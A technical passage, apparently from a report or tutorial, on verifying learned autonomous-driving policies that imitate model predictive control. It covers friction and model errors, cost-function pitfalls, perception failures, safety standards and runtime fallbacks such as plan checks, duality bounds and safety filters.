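A third group should contain states that neither controller reached in the test drives but that a gust, a bump or a sensor error could produce. Changes in heading are especially important to test. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to a junction, three models failed between 18 and 32 per cent of the turns they had otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Two of the models were vulnerable only to rotation towards the inside of the turn, and the third only to rotation towards the outside, so the test needs both directions. For a policy that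 copies MPC, these displacements can extend to the edge of the region where the solver still finds a plan within the limits.

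## Situations that the reference optimisation does not describe

Suppose engineers have proved an error bound for lateral offsets up to 80 centimetres and heading errors up to 5 degrees. The bound covers an offset of 37 centimetres with a heading error of 2.1 degrees, even if that combination never occurred in a test. It does not cover an offset of 1.2 metres. The solver may still find a plan there, so engineers can compare the two controllers' commands, but agreement in a few such states proves nothing about the others. Both controllers can also give the same wrong command when there is ice, a pedestrian or a dirty camera lens, because the MPC's model, constraints or inputs leave these out.

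Checking that the measured state lies inside the certified region doesn't reveal whether the reference optimisation has left something out. The lateral offset, the heading error and their rates can have the same values on ice as on dry asphalt, so a car can be in the middle of the region and still be in a situation that the proof does not cover.

### Braking on a slippery road

A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow, from a speed $v$, stops within

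$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the stopping distance is about 25 metres with a friction of 0.8, which is typical of a dry road, and about 68 metres with a friction of 0.3.

Suppose the MPC assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 and keeps its speed until the last point at which its model predicts it can stop in time. An obstacle appears 40 metres ahead on a road where the coefficient is actually 0.3. The model predicts a stopping distance of 25 metres, so the MPC starts braking when the obstacle is 25 metres away, and the car hits it at almost 16 metres per second. A learned policy that copies the MPC exactly brakes at the same moment and hits the obstacle at the same speed, so the steering and braking errors, the cost gap and the path difference are all zero throughout the drive.

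Braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to 13 metres per second. A controller with the correct friction value could have swerved instead. Moving two metres sideways and straightening again takes about 33 metres at this speed, even on the slippery road, so there was enough room at 40 metres but not at 25. The controller could also have approached at no more than 15 metres per second, from which the car can stop in 40 metres. In both cases the controller must decide before the MPC would start braking.

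Replanning doesn't help much either. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car is 0.5 metres per second faster than the model predicted. The solver starts its next plan from the measured speed, but the MPC is already commanding full braking, so the correction can't make the car brake harder.

A robust MPC could treat the missing friction as a disturbance, but it would then have to keep 68 metres clear at 20 metres per second on every road, including dry ones. The alternative is to estimate the friction while driving and give the estimate to both controllers. They would then brake earlier on ice, but an error in the estimate would affect both.

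Before the car drives, engineers can look for this kind of weakness by solving the reference optimisation again with other parameters. With the friction coefficient set to 0.3 and the obstacle 40 metres ahead, the solver commands full braking or a swerve, or finds no feasible plan, while the copy holds its speed. The disagreement shows that the assumed friction matters in this state. This method only works for parameters that someone has thought to vary.

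### Outside the training range, and with the wrong model

Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, separated the effect of unfamiliar states from the effect of a wrong model. Their simulated task was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car one second behind the one in front. The state consists of the error in the gap, the speed difference and the car's own acceleration. The policy learned by trial and error rather than by copying the MPC. Both controllers used the same vehicle model and nearly the same cost function, so the paper compares the costs they incurred.

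During training, each run began with a gap at most 5 metres too long or too short. In 75 test runs with starting gaps in the same range, the policy's average cost was 5.8 per cent above the optimum. Lin and colleagues then simulated another car cutting in, which left the gap 10 to 20 metres too short. The average excess cost rose to 17.2 per cent, and the excess was larger when the starting gap was further outside the training range. The MPC, with a five-second horizon, stayed within about 0.1 per cent of the optimum in both tests.

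Here the disagreement outside the range came from errors in the learned policy, and the MPC was a reliable reference because its model was exact. An average loss of 17 per cent is fairly mild, but it doesn't limit how large the loss could be when a gap is 30 metres too short.

The result changed when the model was wrong. Neither controller's model included the delay before the car carries out a command. With a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, the two controllers had similar costs. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the MPC's commands kept oscillating, while the learned policy settled.

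In the toy lane-keeping problem, a less faithful copy of the reference can do better. For offsets up to half a metre, the reference removes 60 per cent of the offset at each step. If every command takes effect three steps late, a controller of this kind settles only if it removes less than about 44.5 per cent, so the reference makes the car swing from side to side indefinitely. A copy that removes only 40 per cent differs from the reference by up to 10 centimetres, a third of the largest permitted shift, but it brings the car to the centre.

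Lin and colleagues also tested both controllers on a detailed model of a Toyota Prius following a car that drove three standard speed profiles. The MPC's cost was 7.5 per cent higher than the learned policy's in city driving, 22.2 per cent higher in aggressive driving and 52.2 per cent higher on the highway. This is weaker evidence for the learned policy than it looks, because they did only one run per profile and used the best of three policies they had trained. The MPC would probably also have done better if its model had included the known delay of 0.2 seconds.

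The cost also mixes comfort with safety. On the highway profile, the MPC's peak jerk was about five times the learned policy's, which explains much of the MPC's higher cost. But the MPC kept the gap more accurately. On the aggressive profile, the car came at most 1.2 metres too close under the MPC and 2.2 metres under the learned policy. An engineer who cares mainly about collisions might still prefer the MPC.

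### When the reference optimises the wrong thing

An MPC with a perfect model can still drive badly if its cost function or horizon is poorly chosen. In one of Lin and colleagues' test cases, the car ahead was 5 metres too far away and 5 metres per second faster. The MPC's cost was 2.2 per cent above the optimum with a horizon of 2.8 seconds, and 1,370 per cent above it with a horizon of 2.7 seconds.

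The cost function probably explains the jump. It charges for the size of the gap error and of the commanded acceleration, without squaring them. A short burst of acceleration reduces the gap error for the rest of the plan, and the longer the plan, the more of that benefit it counts. If the horizon is $T$ seconds, the burst pays for itself when

$$\frac{1}{15}\Big(T+\frac{T^2}{2}\Big)>\frac13 ,$$

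where 15 and 3 are the values by which the cost function scales the gap error and the acceleration. The condition holds for $T$ above 2.3 seconds, and the additional charge for jerk and the lag of the engine raise the threshold. Below it, the cheapest plan is to do nothing, at every step, while the car ahead drives away, and an exact copy does the same.

Costs that omit something are harder to notice. The lane-keeping cost in the earlier examples rewards driving in the middle of the lane, even when a cyclist is at the edge. A policy that moves 40 centimetres away from the cyclist has a large steering error and a positive cost gap, although it drives better than the reference. In *Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in Generic Urban Scenarios*, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) say that one reason to learn from recorded city driving is that it is extremely difficult to write a cost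 function that makes a vehicle do what people really want.

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, directly tested the effect of the objective on drones flying through a series of gates as fast as possible. They compared two versions of MPC with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. One version tracked a time-optimal trajectory that had taken hours to compute beforehand. The other balanced progress along a path against deviation from it. The learned policy received a reward for progress through the gates and had no prescribed path. The table gives the share of successful flights and, where any flight succeeded, the average lap time.

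| Test | MPC, fixed trajectory | MPC, progress along a path | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

All three controllers used the simple model for planning or training. To find out why the learned policy performed better with the realistic model, Song and colleagues trained another policy on the same tracking cost as the MPC. Its tracking cost was higher than the MPC's in both simulators, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. Like the MPC, it failed in the realistic simulator. A policy trained with the same algorithm to maximise progress through the gates succeeded there. This policy passed closer to the middle of the gates, which left more room for errors. The time-optimal trajectory, by contrast,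 left almost no thrust for corrections.

If an engineer had used the trajectory-tracking MPC as the reference, the most successful policy would have looked like a poor copy. So a large difference from the reference is a reason to investigate, which requires a more accurate simulator or a real vehicle because the MPC's cost function can't be used to determine which controller is right.

The drone results don't show that learned policies are safer in general. Earlier researchers got the trajectory-tracking MPC to succeed in every real flight by planning with less thrust than the drone could deliver, which slowed the lap to 6.12 seconds. For a passenger car, a slower controller that always succeeds is better than a faster one that succeeds 85 per cent of the time.

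In newer work on cars, *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained driving policies by self-play, in which many simulated cars share the road and learn from the results. The policies come close to the best published scores on several planning benchmarks without having trained on them. Charraut and colleagues argue that planners built from rules or trained by imitation handle regular driving well but struggle with new scenarios. Their results show that a policy can drive well without a reference. They did not compare the policies' commands with those of an MPC, so the results don't show how far the two would differ.

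### Obstacles that neither controller receives

An MPC takes as given a list of positions and speeds that other software produces from camera images. If that software places the lane centre 20 centimetres too far to the left, the MPC and its copy both drive that far off centre, so the copy has no approximation error. If the software misses a stationary car, both drive as if the car were not there.

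Several systems on the market have had trouble with stationary vehicles. The US accident investigator NTSB (2026) examined two fatal crashes in which cars using Ford's hands-free system BlueCruise failed to stop for stationary vehicles, and found that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both. In September 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that the company comma.ai sells devices for, over five crashes that killed three people. Lambert (2026) reports that cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane, and that NHTSA's early view is that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to them.

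It is not yet clear what failed in the openpilot crashes. 汽车商业评论's trade-press report *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) notes that a device can be switched on without controlling the car, and that on some models openpilot only steers while the manufacturer's cruise control brakes. Lambert adds that, according to comma.ai, the device in the fatal Louisiana crash appeared to be running third-party software.

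Software may also fail to detect when reduced visibility has degraded its performance, and so fail to warn the driver properly. NHTSA is investigating this suspected defect in about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with the company's FSD system, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. A controller can't respond to a degraded camera image if its inputs contain no sign of the degradation.

A comparison can include perception if the two controllers get their information from different sources. The network uses the camera, while the MPC uses positions from better sensors or a simulator, as in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. If the camera misses the stationary car, the MPC brakes and the network does not, which reveals the error. This method requires the engineer to know the true position of every relevant object on every test road. The measured difference also combines the effects of missed objects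 and imperfect imitation, so a second comparison with identical inputs is needed to separate them.

### Other drivers

An MPC also has to predict what other road users will do. The cruise controller of Lin and colleagues assumes that the car ahead keeps its present speed. At 20 metres per second, it aims for a gap of 20 metres plus a small standstill distance. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in about 33 metres. The controller can brake at no more than 3 m/s², so the car behind needs about 67 metres even if it reacts immediately. The cars collide unless the standstill distance is more than 13 metres. Until the car ahead brakes, every plan looks safe under the constant-speed assumption, and a learned policy that copies the controller perfectly will follow just as closely.

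In city traffic, predictions also have to include how others react to the car. Chen and colleagues describe a common approach, which predicts the surrounding vehicles' trajectories and then treats the vehicles as moving obstacles. This ignores the possibility that a driver will slow down to let the car in, so in dense traffic the optimiser may find no gap and wait indefinitely. Lin and colleagues cite a study of merging in which a learned policy succeeded far more often than an MPC, although the two had different cost functions. Models from game theory can represent mutual reactions, but Chen and colleagues note that the methods available to them could not solve such models in their general form.

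The opposite mistake is to expect other drivers to make room when they won't. NHTSA is also investigating Avride's fleet of about 200 automated cars after 16 crashes, some of which involved lane changes into other vehicles. The agency lists the cars' assertiveness among its concerns. If an MPC expects another driver to yield and moves into an occupied space, a learned policy that copies it will do the same.

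In self-play, every car in the simulation responds to the others, so the policy trains with their reactions. But learned policies control the other cars too, and human drivers may yield less often or later than these policies do. Testing against recorded or independently modelled drivers checks for this difference better than testing against more copies of the same policy.

### What is left of MPC in openpilot

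Some current systems no longer contain a reference to check the policy against. openpilot is a well-documented example because comma.ai publishes its software and describes the changes.

In earlier versions of openpilot, a neural network used camera images to predict the path a human would drive, and an MPC computed a feasible trajectory from the car's present position towards that path. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai first removed the steering MPC from the car and used it only in training, to calculate the commands that the network should learn. At that stage, the network was a learned copy of the MPC, of the kind the previous sections describe, and one could have compared the two on the same predicted path.

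Version 0.10, released in 2025, removed MPC from steering, both in training and in the car. It also removed MPC from speed control in Experimental mode, while the default mode, Chill, kept a classical policy for following the car ahead. comma.ai said it made the change because MPC needed careful tuning to be aggressive enough but not too aggressive.

The replacement is a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show after each command. It has two billion parameters, and comma.ai trained it on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. During training, it receives images from the future of the recorded drive, so it can propose commands that bring the car back to where the human driver went. A much smaller network, the policy, learns to produce those commands from past images alone. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes the method for steering. In *openpilot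 0.11* (2026), the world model generates the training videos as well as the commands, so the policy trains entirely in a learned simulator.

One can still measure how closely the small network matches the world model, but one can conclude far less from the result than from a comparison with MPC. The world model has no stated cost function, no hard limit on lateral offset and no terminal set, so there is no invariant set to prove anything about. It also needs future images, which are available for recorded and simulated drives but not while a real car is driving.

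An engineer could again build an MPC for openpilot, for instance one that follows the path the network has chosen. The engineer could use it to check whether the commands lead smoothly to that path, but not whether the path is sensible, and choosing the path involves most of the difficult decisions in an end-to-end system. Ordinary feedback controllers still run below the network. comma.ai's post *Autonomy* explains that they try to achieve the curvature and acceleration that the policy requests, and that their errors affect the driving. An MPC with a good vehicle model would be a suitable reference for these controllers.

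Classical policies also handle a shrinking share of driving. Experimental mode has become more popular than the older cruise control among users of the development version, according to comma.ai. The policy in Experimental mode still has to recognise vehicles, but it has no explicit rule for doing so. Even the classical policy depends on a network to find the car ahead. Before version 0.10, comma.ai excluded 78 per cent of low-speed frames when training that part of the network. It then reduced the share to 52 per cent and tested the change in 25 simulated approaches to a stationary car. The change improved the detection of stopped cars. A comparison with an MPC that received the network's own detections would not have revealed the earlier weakness in detecting them.

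openpilot isn't unusual in learning to drive from camera images without an MPC. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that trains in under a day on eight graphics processors. The group evaluates it on six driving benchmarks. One problem its training addresses is the copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat the car's recent motion because that is usually close to what the expert does next. Such a policy can score well on command error and fail when a situation requires a sudden change. If an MPC's steering changes by more than a degree in only 2 per cent of steps, simply repeating its previous command is accurate to within a degree 98 per cent of the time.

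### What safety rules require

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including software faults. One method it recommends is back-to-back testing, in which engineers give the same inputs to a design model and to the code produced from it, then compare the outputs. Comparing an MPC with its learned copy resembles this test, except that code should match its model apart from rounding, while a network differs from the MPC by design. The engineer therefore has to justify the tolerance, for example with a robust MPC.

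Back-to-back testing is better suited to the next step, comparing the trained network with the version that runs on the car's processor. Embedded versions often store the weights at lower precision. If this changes the steering by up to 0.3 degrees, that difference adds to the worst-case error, and a proof about the original network covers the car only if enough margin remains.

The friction example falls under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. The standard distinguishes known from unknown hazardous scenarios and requires evidence that the remaining risk from both is acceptably low. Comparing the policy with the MPC does little to find unknown scenarios, because the two controllers share their assumptions. Varying the model's parameters, driving on real roads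 and studying incidents are more likely to reveal them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both approaches to components that use AI. It extends the safety work to the data and the component's whole life cycle. For a learned steering policy, the evidence would include the choice of training states and the reasons for excluding some of them.

The United Nations adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. A manufacturer has to present a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The draft that Sidley analysed sets no single performance metric. According to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs,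 the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

In such a safety case, a bound on the difference from an MPC could support the claim that the network carries out the specified control law within a stated region. The manufacturer would need other evidence for perception, the behaviour of other road users and the choice of control law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as the required settings for validation. UN News (2026) adds that simulation tools must meet strict credibility criteria. For a comparison with MPC, that would presumably mean showing that the vehicle model is accurate enough, which neither $\gamma$ nor the cost gap can establish.

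The UN rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this concept, either by using a reference driver or by assessing the system's behaviour in other ways. A reference driver is useful for judging outcomes, such as whether a careful person would have avoided a given collision. On the slippery road, a careful person would have slowed down before the obstacle appeared, so this comparison could expose the mistake that the MPC and its copy share.

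CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that the new rules do not cover assisted driving. A lane-keeping system that requires an attentive driver therefore falls outside them. How the rules will apply to networks that turn camera images directly into control commands is still under discussion. A follow-up group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs includes end-to-end systems, the safety of the intended functionality and the assessment of the competent and careful driver.

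## Checking and falling back while the car is driving

A safety proof completed before the car drives has to cover every state in a region, but a check during the drive only has to cover the current state, so nobody needs to predict which states the car will reach. The original optimisation is useful for such checks even when there is no time to solve it, because simulating a given plan and adding up its cost is much faster than searching for the best plan. The table lists four designs, some of which need only part of the optimisation.

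| Design | What the network supplies | Test at each step | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check | A full sequence of commands | Does the plan satisfy the limits and cost less than the stored plan? | Follow the stored plan |
| Duality check | A full sequence of commands, and multipliers from a second network | Does the plan satisfy the limits, and is its cost close to a lower bound? | Switch to a backup controller |
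| Safety filter | One command | Does the next state keep enough margin? | Apply the nearest command that does |
| Uncertainty handover | One command and an uncertainty score | Is the score below a threshold? | Return control to the MPC |

### A stored plan as the fallback

In *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023), Hose, Köhler and colleagues train a network to output the whole plan instead of only its first command. At each time step, their algorithm works as follows.

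1. The network proposes a plan for the measured state.
2. The algorithm simulates the plan with the MPC's model and checks that it satisfies every limit and ends in the terminal set.
3. If the plan passes, the algorithm compares its cost with that of a stored plan and chooses the cheaper one. If it fails, the algorithm chooses the stored plan.
4. The system applies the first command of the chosen plan. The remaining commands, followed by one from a simple controller that keeps the state in the terminal set, become the new stored plan.

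The new stored plan is the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility, so it is feasible and has a lower cost than the plan it came from. The next chosen plan never has a higher cost than the stored one, so the cost keeps falling until the system settles. None of this depends on the network's accuracy. Even a network with random outputs would be safe, because the algorithm would reject its bad plans.

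Suppose that in the toy problem with terminal cost $1.618x^2$, the car is 20 centimetres off centre and the stored plan shifts it back by 12 and then 5 centimetres. The network proposes two shifts of 5 centimetres. Its plan satisfies every limit but has a cost of 0.084, compared with 0.065 for the stored plan, so the car follows the stored plan and shifts by 12 centimetres. The stored plan's cost is already within 0.0001 of the lowest possible, so even an excellent network could hardly improve on it.

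Frequent use of the stored plan doesn't necessarily mean that the network is bad. In simulations by Hose and colleagues of a chemical reactor with two state variables, the network alone stayed within the limits in 99.9 per cent of runs, but the algorithm still used the stored plan in 48.8 per cent of steps, almost always because that plan scored better on the control objective. For a quadcopter with ten state variables flying near a wall, the network alone broke a limit in 15.2 per cent of runs, but the algorithm used the stored plan in only 8.16 per cent of steps. With the check, no run of either system broke a limit.

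The network and the check together took 0.083 milliseconds for the reactor and 0.211 for the quadcopter. The full solver's reported times were 0.4 to 9.6 seconds, partly because it had no warm start. A single solver iteration took 0.7 milliseconds for the reactor and 2.4 for the quadcopter, but one iteration may return a plan that breaks the limits.

To make rejections rarer, Hose and colleagues train the network on a robust MPC. If every command in the network's plan is within the permitted error of the robust plan, the network's plan satisfies the original limits. A larger error invalidates the safety proof in the offline method of Alsmeier and colleagues, but in Hose and colleagues' method it only means that the system may have to use the stored plan.

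Hose and colleagues assumed an exact model in their simulations and leave model errors to future work. If the algorithm rejects several plans in a row, the car keeps following a stored plan, whose commands were chosen for predicted states, and doesn't correct for new measurements. An unexpected heading error then makes the car drift sideways until the algorithm accepts a new plan. The algorithm also doesn't recheck, from the measured state, whether the stored plan stays within the limits. A version for cars would need this check and tighter limits that leave room for the drift.

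### A lower bound on the optimal cost

The plan check shows which of two plans has the lower objective value, but not how far either is from the optimum. *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2019) bounds that distance without solving the optimisation. One network outputs a plan $v$, and another outputs a vector $\lambda$ of nonnegative multipliers, one for each constraint.

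Let $J(v)$ be the cost of a plan, and write the limits as $c(v)\le0$. For the best plan $v^*$ and any such $\lambda$,

$$D(\lambda)=\min_v\big[J(v)+\lambda^{\top}c(v)\big]\le J(v^*)+\lambda^{\top}c(v^*)$$

$$\le J(v^*) .$$

The first inequality holds because a minimum is never larger than the value at one particular plan. The second holds because $\lambda$ is non-negative and $c(v^*)$ is not positive. This result is called weak duality. The cost of the network's plan therefore exceeds the optimal cost by at most $J(v)-D(\lambda)$. The same bound applies to the cost gap, which counts only the extra cost of forcing the first command. For a linear model with quadratic costs, $D(\lambda)$ can be computed from an explicit formula with simple arithmetic.

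The clipped control law from the exact comparison minimises $\tfrac12(u+x)^2$ with $u$ between −1 and 1. At $x=2$ the best command is −1, with a cost of 0.5. If a copy commands −0.9, its cost is 0.605. With the constraint $u \ge -1$ active, the lower bound on the minimum cost is $D(\lambda)=\lambda-\tfrac12\lambda^2$. If the second network outputs $\lambda=0.8$, this bound is 0.48, so the copy's extra cost is at most 0.125. Its true extra cost is 0.105. If the network instead outputs a poor estimate of $\lambda=0.2$, the upper bound on the extra cost rises to 0.425. A bad second network can therefore cause false alarms, but it can't make a plan pass when its extra cost is too high.

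Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a chassis controller, which computes the turning moment, rolling moment and sideways force that a car should produce. The system switches to a backup controller if the plan breaks a limit, a multiplier is negative or the bound on the extra cost exceeds 4. In a million random situations, this bound averaged 0.053, while the true extra cost averaged 0.0034. The bound exceeded 4 in about 0.001 per cent of them, and these were all false alarms because the true extra cost never exceeded 2.08.

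On a car's electronic control unit, the learned controller took 1.8 milliseconds on average, compared with 18.7 for a fast solver. The target was one command every 10 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues also tested the controller in a real Hyundai Genesis. The car made a single lane change lasting about 12 seconds while accelerating from 3 to 21.5 metres per second. The average extra cost was 1.1 per cent, and the backup controller never took over. This was expected with about 1,200 decisions and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but it means the test provides no evidence about the backup.

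A plan that passes the duality check may still be unsafe. The chassis controller constrains only its forces and moments and their rates of change, so a plan that leaves the lane can pass. Wang and colleagues also note that the check doesn't establish stability. A fixed threshold of 4 lets the optimal cost rise when the stage cost is below 4. Comparing the bound with the current stage cost would solve this for an MPC with a suitable terminal set and terminal cost, but the chassis controller has neither. For a nonlinear model, computing $D(\lambda)$ requires finding a global minimum, and even the best multipliers may give a lower bound far below the optimal cost.

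### The nearest safe command

A safety filter changes the network's command as little as possible. Let $m(x)$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states. The filter solves

$$\min_{u\in\mathcal U}\ |u-\pi(x)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(f(x,u))\ge(1-\gamma)\,m(x),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the margin that one step may use up. If the toy car must stay within 50 centimetres of the centre, $m$ can be the remaining distance to that limit. At an offset of 40 centimetres with $\gamma=0.5$, the car may move outwards by at most 5 centimetres. The filter reduces an outward shift of 8 centimetres to 5 and leaves any inward shift within the command limits unchanged.

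For a real car, a useful margin has to include heading, speed and friction as well as distance to the line. A car heading 5 degrees outwards at 20 metres per second moves sideways at 1.7 metres per second. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, it needs about 19 centimetres to stop this movement, so a car 10 centimetres from the line will cross it whatever the filter commands. With a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 52 centimetres. Including all these factors makes the margin hard to calculate. A predictive safety filter avoids the calculation by searching online for a complete safe plan close to the network's, but it has to solve an optimisation much like the original MPC at every step.

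Two research groups recently tested filters with learned margins on full-size cars. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) filtered the commands of a human driver on an oval track six metres wide. The calculation took about 3 milliseconds. The filter changed the front-wheel angle by up to 34 degrees and slowed the car before the bends, and the car stayed on the track. When they simulated one bend with the driver's original commands, the car left the track.

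Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a safety filter by asking a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor. At each step, the filter predicts the results of 129 candidate commands and, among those that keep enough margin, applies the one closest to the driver's. If none keeps enough margin, a learned recovery policy takes over. The filter changed 84.1 per cent of the driver's commands, and close to the boundary it often reversed the steering. The car's centre of gravity stayed within the corridor throughout, at speeds of up to 20.8 metres per second. The filter did not protect the car's corners, because the margin does not account for the car's width.

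The filter needs a fairly accurate friction estimate. In simulations with a true coefficient of 0.92, an error of 0.10 caused no failures. With an error of 0.20, the car left the corridor in 40 per cent of runs when the estimate was too low and 43 per cent when it was too high, so underestimating friction is not a safe default. When the true value was 0.72 and the filter assumed 0.92, the failure rate was 73 per cent. The real tests were on dry ground with assumed values from 0.80 to 1.00, so they did not reach the errors that caused failures in simulation.

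In both projects, a neural network computed the margin, and Sahin and colleagues describe theirs as uncertified. In the simulations by Dallas and colleagues, the failure rate was still 8 per cent after long training. The commands came from people or, in some of Sahin and colleagues' drives, from a conventional racing controller, so the intervention rates don't predict how often a filter would correct a network that copies an MPC.

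Two simulation studies tested safety filters on learned driving policies. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) used a deliberately undertrained policy that caused between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per run on average in four traffic scenarios without the filter, and none with it. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), three versions of a filter for adaptive cruise control each made between 1,132 and 1,286 unsafe drives safe and made no safe drive unsafe. The simulator gave this filter the exact state, which a real car can't provide.

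### Handing control back when the network is unsure

Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, train a network to steer from camera images and hand control to the MPC when the network's total uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The total combines two estimates. For the first, they run each image through the network several times, switching off different random connections each time. If the steering angles vary widely, the image is probably unlike the training data. The second comes from an additional network output, which estimates the noise that more training data would not remove.

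They chose the threshold by reinforcement learning, with a large reward for completing the task and a small one for every step the network drove. Without the small reward, the best threshold would be zero, and the MPC would always drive.

In simulation, a one-fifth-scale car driving at 5 metres per second met a kind of obstacle that wasn't in the training data. The uncertainty rose, and the MPC took over in time to avoid it, but Lee and colleagues admit that the rise came "far later than would be ideal". A late warning may be good enough at 5 metres per second, because a car can stop from that speed in 1.6 metres on a dry road, but stopping from 20 metres per second takes 16 times that distance.

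A low score doesn't prove the command is right. The toy copy that always commands zero gives the same output whichever connections are switched off, so this test gives it an uncertainty of zero even where its error is 30 centimetres. Lee and colleagues found in another task that the score depended on the size of an unfamiliar object and was extremely sensitive to its colour. A small obstacle in a familiar colour might therefore cause no alarm. The plan check would reject a plan that hits the obstacle if the car has detected it.

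### What the fallback depends on

To get the first stored plan, Hose and colleagues suggest starting in a steady state, where a safe plan is easy to construct, or solving the MPC once beforehand. They also suggest a practical alternative, letting the network drive without protection until it produces its first feasible plan. Wang and colleagues note that the first plan may require the full solver.

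This problem can return at any moment in traffic. The proof assumes that the limits stay the same, but a cyclist who appears ahead adds a new one, and the stored plan may now lead to a collision. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes three fallbacks for an MPC that runs out of time: the latest safe trajectory from the unfinished calculation, the part of the previous plan that is still valid, and a separate plan to stop the car. A second processor can keep the stopping plan ready.

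Stopping isn't always the best response. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) compared fallbacks in simulated highway driving at 10 metres per second with a sudden loss of friction. Every design with a single fallback, whether braking or a lane change to a fixed side, failed in at least 14 per cent of trials. A filter that chose among several fallbacks failed in none and took about 6 milliseconds per step.

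If the fallback is the full MPC, the processor has to be fast enough to run it. For their chassis controller, Zhang and colleagues estimate that starting the solver from the two networks' outputs could save up to half its time. The solver would still need about 9 milliseconds and the networks 1.8, which together exceed the 10 available. Solution times vary more for more complicated problems. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), the median solution time was 28.4 milliseconds over 28,131 solutions, but 1 per cent took more than 1.08 seconds and the slowest took 5.74 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 22 metres in 1.08 seconds and 115 metres in 5.74.

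Calling the solver only when needed reduces average computation but not the peak. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a network to choose between three MPCs in simulated traffic. It chose the most computationally demanding one in only 1.4 per cent of steps, which cut the average computing time to nearly a third. The processor must still be able to run that controller in those steps. Running the full solver beside the network at every step would eliminate this reduction. An engineer could run it on occasional states to collect errors for retraining, but the result might come too late to correct the command.

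Some designs keep a solver running in the car but give it a smaller problem. In *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a network trained with a long-horizon teacher adjusts the cost function of a short-horizon MPC, which the car solves at every step. A network that directly copied the teacher's commands crashed in 89 of 100 races with obstacles, probably because no solver enforced the limits.

Every check that predicts the car's motion also depends on the model. On the slippery road in the earlier braking example, a plan check that assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 accepts both the network's plan and the stored plan until it is too late to stop. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) reduces this risk by simulating each plan, including its fallback, under sampled uncertainties and accepting it only if it ends in a safe set. An obstacle that the car hasn't detected is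 missing from all these simulations. In *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues add an MPC that can depart from a network's planned path but gets its obstacle map from the same network.

The fallback also needs testing. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), neither of the two monitors that could activate the driving system's fallback did so on the benchmark, so the results don't show how well the fallback works, as in the Hyundai test. An engineer can force the fallback to act by corrupting the network's commands on a closed track, much as the professional driver did for Sahin and colleagues. The test should include the moment when control returns to the network, because the fallback may leave the car in a state that the network has never encountered.

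## Proving properties of the learned policy without a reference

A policy can fail a comparison with the reference and still be safe. For example, a copy of the toy controller that removes only 30 per cent of the offset at each step, instead of 60, fails a strict test of agreement. But the offset still shrinks at every step, so a car that starts in the lane stays there.

That last argument uses only the learned policy and a model of the car, so it also works for policies trained without MPC, whether by trial and error or from human driving. Two main methods extend it to real networks. Reachability analysis computes every state the car could be in at each step and checks that none is unsafe. A Lyapunov certificate proves that an energy-like quantity falls at every step.

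### Following a set of states

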